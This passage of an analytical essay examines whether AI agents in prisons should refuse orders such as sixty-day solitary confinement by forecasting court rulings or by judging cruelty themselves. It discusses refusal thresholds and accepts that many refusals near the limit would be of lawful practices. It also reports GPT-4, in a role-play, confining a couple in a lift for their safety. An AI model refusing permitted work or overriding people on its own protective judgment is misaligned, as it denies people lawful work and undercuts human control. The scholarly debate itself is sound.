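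An agent could also be unsure which theory is right. If it thinks inclusive and exclusive positivism are equally likely and is 90 per cent sure that the confinement is cruel, it should put the chance that the confinement is already unlawful at 45 per cent (0.5 × 0.9). That is well above the limit, so it refuses, and it doesn't have to settle which theory is right. If it is only 30 per cent sure that the confinement is cruel, the chance is 15 per cent and it schedules the confinement.

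A law-following agent should forecast how judges would rule if they decided whether the confinement was cruel, which here means using the 60 per cent. Suppose that judges would decide that question in only one such lawsuit in four and would dismiss the rest on grounds of immunity. The chance that a given suit ends in a ruling against the confinement is then 15 per cent (0.6 × 0.25), which is under the limit. The bad man would care about this smaller figure, or a still smaller one, since guards usually owe no damages unless an earlier ruling condemned the practice or, as in *Hope v. Pelzer*, the cruelty was obvious. If a law-following agent used the 15 per cent, it would be treating the courts' habit of avoiding a question as permission.

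### What the theory of law decides

The prison example suggests that the theory of law does not decide whether an AI must anticipate moral rulings. The AI may not need to act ahead of the courts even if the Constitution already forbids cruelty, and it may still have rulings to anticipate even if courts make the law.

Under inclusive positivism, the agent has to judge whether a punishment is cruel, which isn't the same as predicting what courts will say. In 1970 a good forecaster would have thought it very unlikely that the Supreme Court would soon strike down Henry Montgomery's sentence. An agent that followed the forecast would have processed his papers without objection, while one that judged the sentence's cruelty might have refused. Telling the agent to predict what courts will eventually say wouldn't help either, because nobody in 1970 could have reliably forecast what they would say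 in 2012.

Exclusive positivism allows an agent to anticipate a court's ruling, but implies that the agent isn't yet enforcing existing law when it does so. A legislature could still require prison agents to refuse whatever a court would probably condemn, much as a careful lawyer advises a client to avoid a practice that judges are likely to stop. Designers could also give the agent the official's own duty to weigh cruelty, which Raz thought binds a warden morally whether or not the law adds to it. An agent with that duty would refuse when it judged the confinement cruel, as the inclusive positivist's agent does.

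The theory does matter when an instruction says only "follow the law". It also affects how to test an agent. *Law-Following AI* proposes requiring agents in sensitive government roles to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before deployment. Examiners who put the sixty-day confinement on the test would need to know the right answer. For an inclusive positivist, that depends on whether the confinement is cruel. An exclusive positivist would have to drop the question or grade only whether the agent weighed cruelty before acting.

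Some critics doubt that an AI agent that judges cruelty is still following the law. Proponents of law-following AI prefer alignment with law to alignment with moral values partly because democratic institutions make the law and legal rules are clearer than moral ones. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an agent that follows only the letter of the law will exploit its wording, while one that follows its spirit needs moral judgment, so the task "collapses back into value alignment". Moral clauses make the problem worse, because applying even the letter of the Eighth Amendment requires a judgment about cruelty. But that judgment is fairly narrow, since the agent would have to decide whether a punishment is cruel, not what is best for society. It would do so because an enacted text makes cruelty legally relevant, which gives its refusal a democratic basis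 that a company's own list of values lacks, though it doesn't guarantee that the agent judges cruelty well.

### How well models predict rulings

A rule that relies on predicted rulings depends on how accurate the predictions are. Researchers have often tested models on published judgments, which courts write after they have decided. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects the results. They collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal and had models predict from short summaries whether each claim won, lost or ended some other way. They scored the predictions from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to the three outcomes so that always choosing the most common one scores low. The best model scored 0.62, and law PhD students specialising in employment law scored about 0.51 using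 the same summaries.

The summaries contained hints about the results. A model given only 200 telltale three-word phrases, such as "claimant failed to", scored 0.56, better than the students did. When the researchers removed those phrases and retrained the best model, its score hardly fell. Watson and his colleagues conclude that the judgments still contain useful signals. Some hints probably survived, though, since two legal reviewers agreed only 73 per cent of the time about which phrases gave the result away. Watson and his colleagues also describe earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights in which models did worse with documents written before the judgment, the kind a prison agent would have.

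Testing models on cases that courts decide after the models' training has ended is safer. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the US Supreme Court term that began in October 2025, after all four models had been released. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions with surprising accuracy, but the usual measures overstated their performance. *The Economist* asked models about pending cases from the same term, and Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025) invited the public to compete with the models. Companies have since replaced all four models that Stillwell and Harrington tested, and newer ones may well do better.

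Stiglitz (2026) trained a specialised model on fifteen years of Supreme Court material and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model predicted 74 per cent of the justices' votes and 82 per cent of the results, and did better than human crowds on results. This is impressive, but a forecaster who always guessed "reverse" would get about 70 per cent of results right, because the Court reverses roughly that share of the decisions it reviews.

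Stiglitz's model learns the personalities, preferences and legal commitments of the sitting justices. That is a sensible way to forecast votes, but it makes the model a doubtful guide for a law-following agent, because its forecasts would change with every appointment and rely on the kind of information that an *Erie* guess normally leaves out.

Even a very good Supreme Court forecaster might do badly on the sixty-day confinement. By the time the justices hear a case, lower courts have ruled on it and lawyers have written briefs, but the agent has to forecast a case that nobody has filed. A risk limit also requires the agent's probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that courts would condemn about six in ten of the practices it gives a 60 per cent chance of being condemned. First rulings under the Eighth Amendment are so rare that researchers would struggle to collect enough of them to check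 this.

Agents can also be out of date about existing law. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on statutes that legislatures had amended after the models' training ended. Without access to outside sources, ChatGPT-5.1 gave the right outcome about 40 per cent of the time, although guessing would give 50 per cent on questions with two possible answers. None of its legal reasoning was correct. The models rarely declined to answer and usually applied the old provisions with confidence. A prison agent with the same weakness might enforce a rule that a court struck down last month. Access to a current legal database should largely solve this problem, but the agent would still have to decide what to do when no court has ruled.

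### How models read moral rules

If designers want the agent to judge cruelty for itself, its reading of the word has to be reasonably stable. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of something similar, in which five openly available models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. On a rule about recognising a right to equality and fair treatment, this happened in more than 85 per cent.

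These figures probably exaggerate how much models would disagree about what is "cruel". One dissenter among the five models was enough to count as disagreement, and many of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with equality, so the models may have differed mostly over how to treat replies that never touched on it. A prison order, by contrast, raises the question of cruelty directly.

The models tended to read rules broadly, but most read a few narrowly, including one about being ethical and avoiding toxicity. A broad reading isn't always the more humane one. In one reported dialogue, GPT-4 played the operator of a lift and had to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. After hearing about an epidemic and a lockdown, it shut a couple in the lift for their own safety. It released them later, reasoning that further confinement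 would do more harm than good. An agent with a broad idea of protection might easily justify keeping someone alone in a cell for sixty days.

The researchers took the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and gave the models one of twelve methods for interpreting them, based on the principles judges use to read statutes, such as keeping closely to the text or following its purpose. On average, the models then agreed more often, although how much each method helped varied from rule to rule. But models that agree could still all be making the same mistake.

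Designers can't avoid choosing a method of interpretation, as scholars pointed out at a 2025 workshop in Cambridge. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records a question about whether an agent should be a textualist, who keeps to the words of a law, or a purposivist, who looks to its aims. Participants thought predicting judgments was crucial but "not the whole picture", because legal institutions also depend on explanations. A warden who receives only a prediction of "60 per cent" doesn't learn what is wrong with the confinement. If the agent explains that the problem is the lack of any human contact, the warden can arrange for a guard or a chaplain to visit.

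The proceedings also describe research by Yonathan Arbel on whether models judge reasonableness as people do. Human jurors deciding whether someone was careless give more weight to how common a precaution is than to what it costs, and the models did the same. A model that reproduces public attitudes could be a useful guide if "cruel" means what society now condemns. But if "cruel" refers to moral truth, matching public attitudes is a weakness, because such a model would probably have accepted Montgomery's sentence in 1970 as readily as most Americans did.

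### Needless refusals

An agent with a 20 per cent limit will often refuse things that courts would have allowed. If its forecasts are accurate, about four in five of its refusals close to the limit will be of lawful practices. Lawfare notes that AI developers already have to avoid refusing too little as well as refusing too much, which makes a product less useful without making it safer.

Whether 20 per cent is too cautious depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly confining a man is four times as bad as wrongly refusing to confine him, the expected harms are equal at 20 per cent (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). The limit should vary with the stakes. Two months without human contact can do lasting damage, and the warden can usually punish spitting in some other way, so a limit below 20 per cent would be easy to defend there, though it would be absurd for a late meal.

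Refusing can also be more dangerous than complying. The Eighth Amendment obliges prisons to protect inmates from one another, so an agent that refused to isolate a violent man might help cause a violation. The agent should offer a lawful alternative, such as ordinary isolation with daily visits, and refer the dispute to a person. Law-following AI would lose much of its value if agents had to consult lawyers about every legal question, but entirely new forms of confinement are rare enough that agents could consult a lawyer about each one.

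People also resent perfect enforcement of rules they otherwise accept, such as speed limits. This is a good reason to let agents tolerate minor infringements of many laws, but not to give prisons the same latitude over cruelty, since few people want officials to be allowed to be even slightly cruel.

### Freezing the law

Courts rule on a practice only after someone has adopted it and someone else has challenged it. If all agents refused any practice that a court might condemn, judges would have fewer chances to decide what the clause forbids, and the state might never learn that a particular form of confinement is acceptable. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience in order to develop. The ruling that ended the execution of juvenile offenders, for example, came about because Missouri's highest court declined to follow a precedent.

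An agent that follows predictions of how courts will rule could also slow change. Because its predictions come from past decisions, it would confidently approve cruel practices that courts have long accepted, and perhaps nobody inside the prison would question them. Some reforms have begun when an official refused to do what every court then allowed. An agent that also judges for itself whether a practice is cruel could occasionally refuse in the same way, though this again raises the worry that it will reach unorthodox conclusions.

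The loss of test cases seems manageable. A prisoner who learns of a planned confinement can ask a court to stop it before it starts. If the agent refuses to schedule it, a human official can still do so and defend the decision in court. A legislature could also let prisons submit new practices to state judges in advance. Federal courts can't review practices this way because they decide only real disputes.

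### One reading applied everywhere

When thousands of wardens interpret "cruel", their mistakes differ, and courts can compare the results. If prisons in many states used the same agent, one mistaken interpretation of "cruel" would affect all of them at once. Disagreements among He's five models suggest that prisons using different agents might treat identical prisoners differently.

If one trial judge's ruling could change how every law-following agent reads the Constitution, that judge would have extraordinary power, and people would have strong reasons to pressure the court. O'Keefe and his colleagues suggest that a panel of trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, should be the first to hear disputes about the law governing such agents. American law already sends some election cases to three-judge panels because public acceptance of those decisions is especially important.

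Presidents could gain similar influence. A president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and usually leaves this to the Justice Department. An AI agent in a federal prison that follows predicted court rulings might refuse to carry out a confinement that the department has officially approved. O'Keefe and his colleagues leave open whether Congress could require such a refusal without intruding on the president's authority. If it can't, the safeguard would be weakest where a government is most determined to use a punishment that no court has yet considered.
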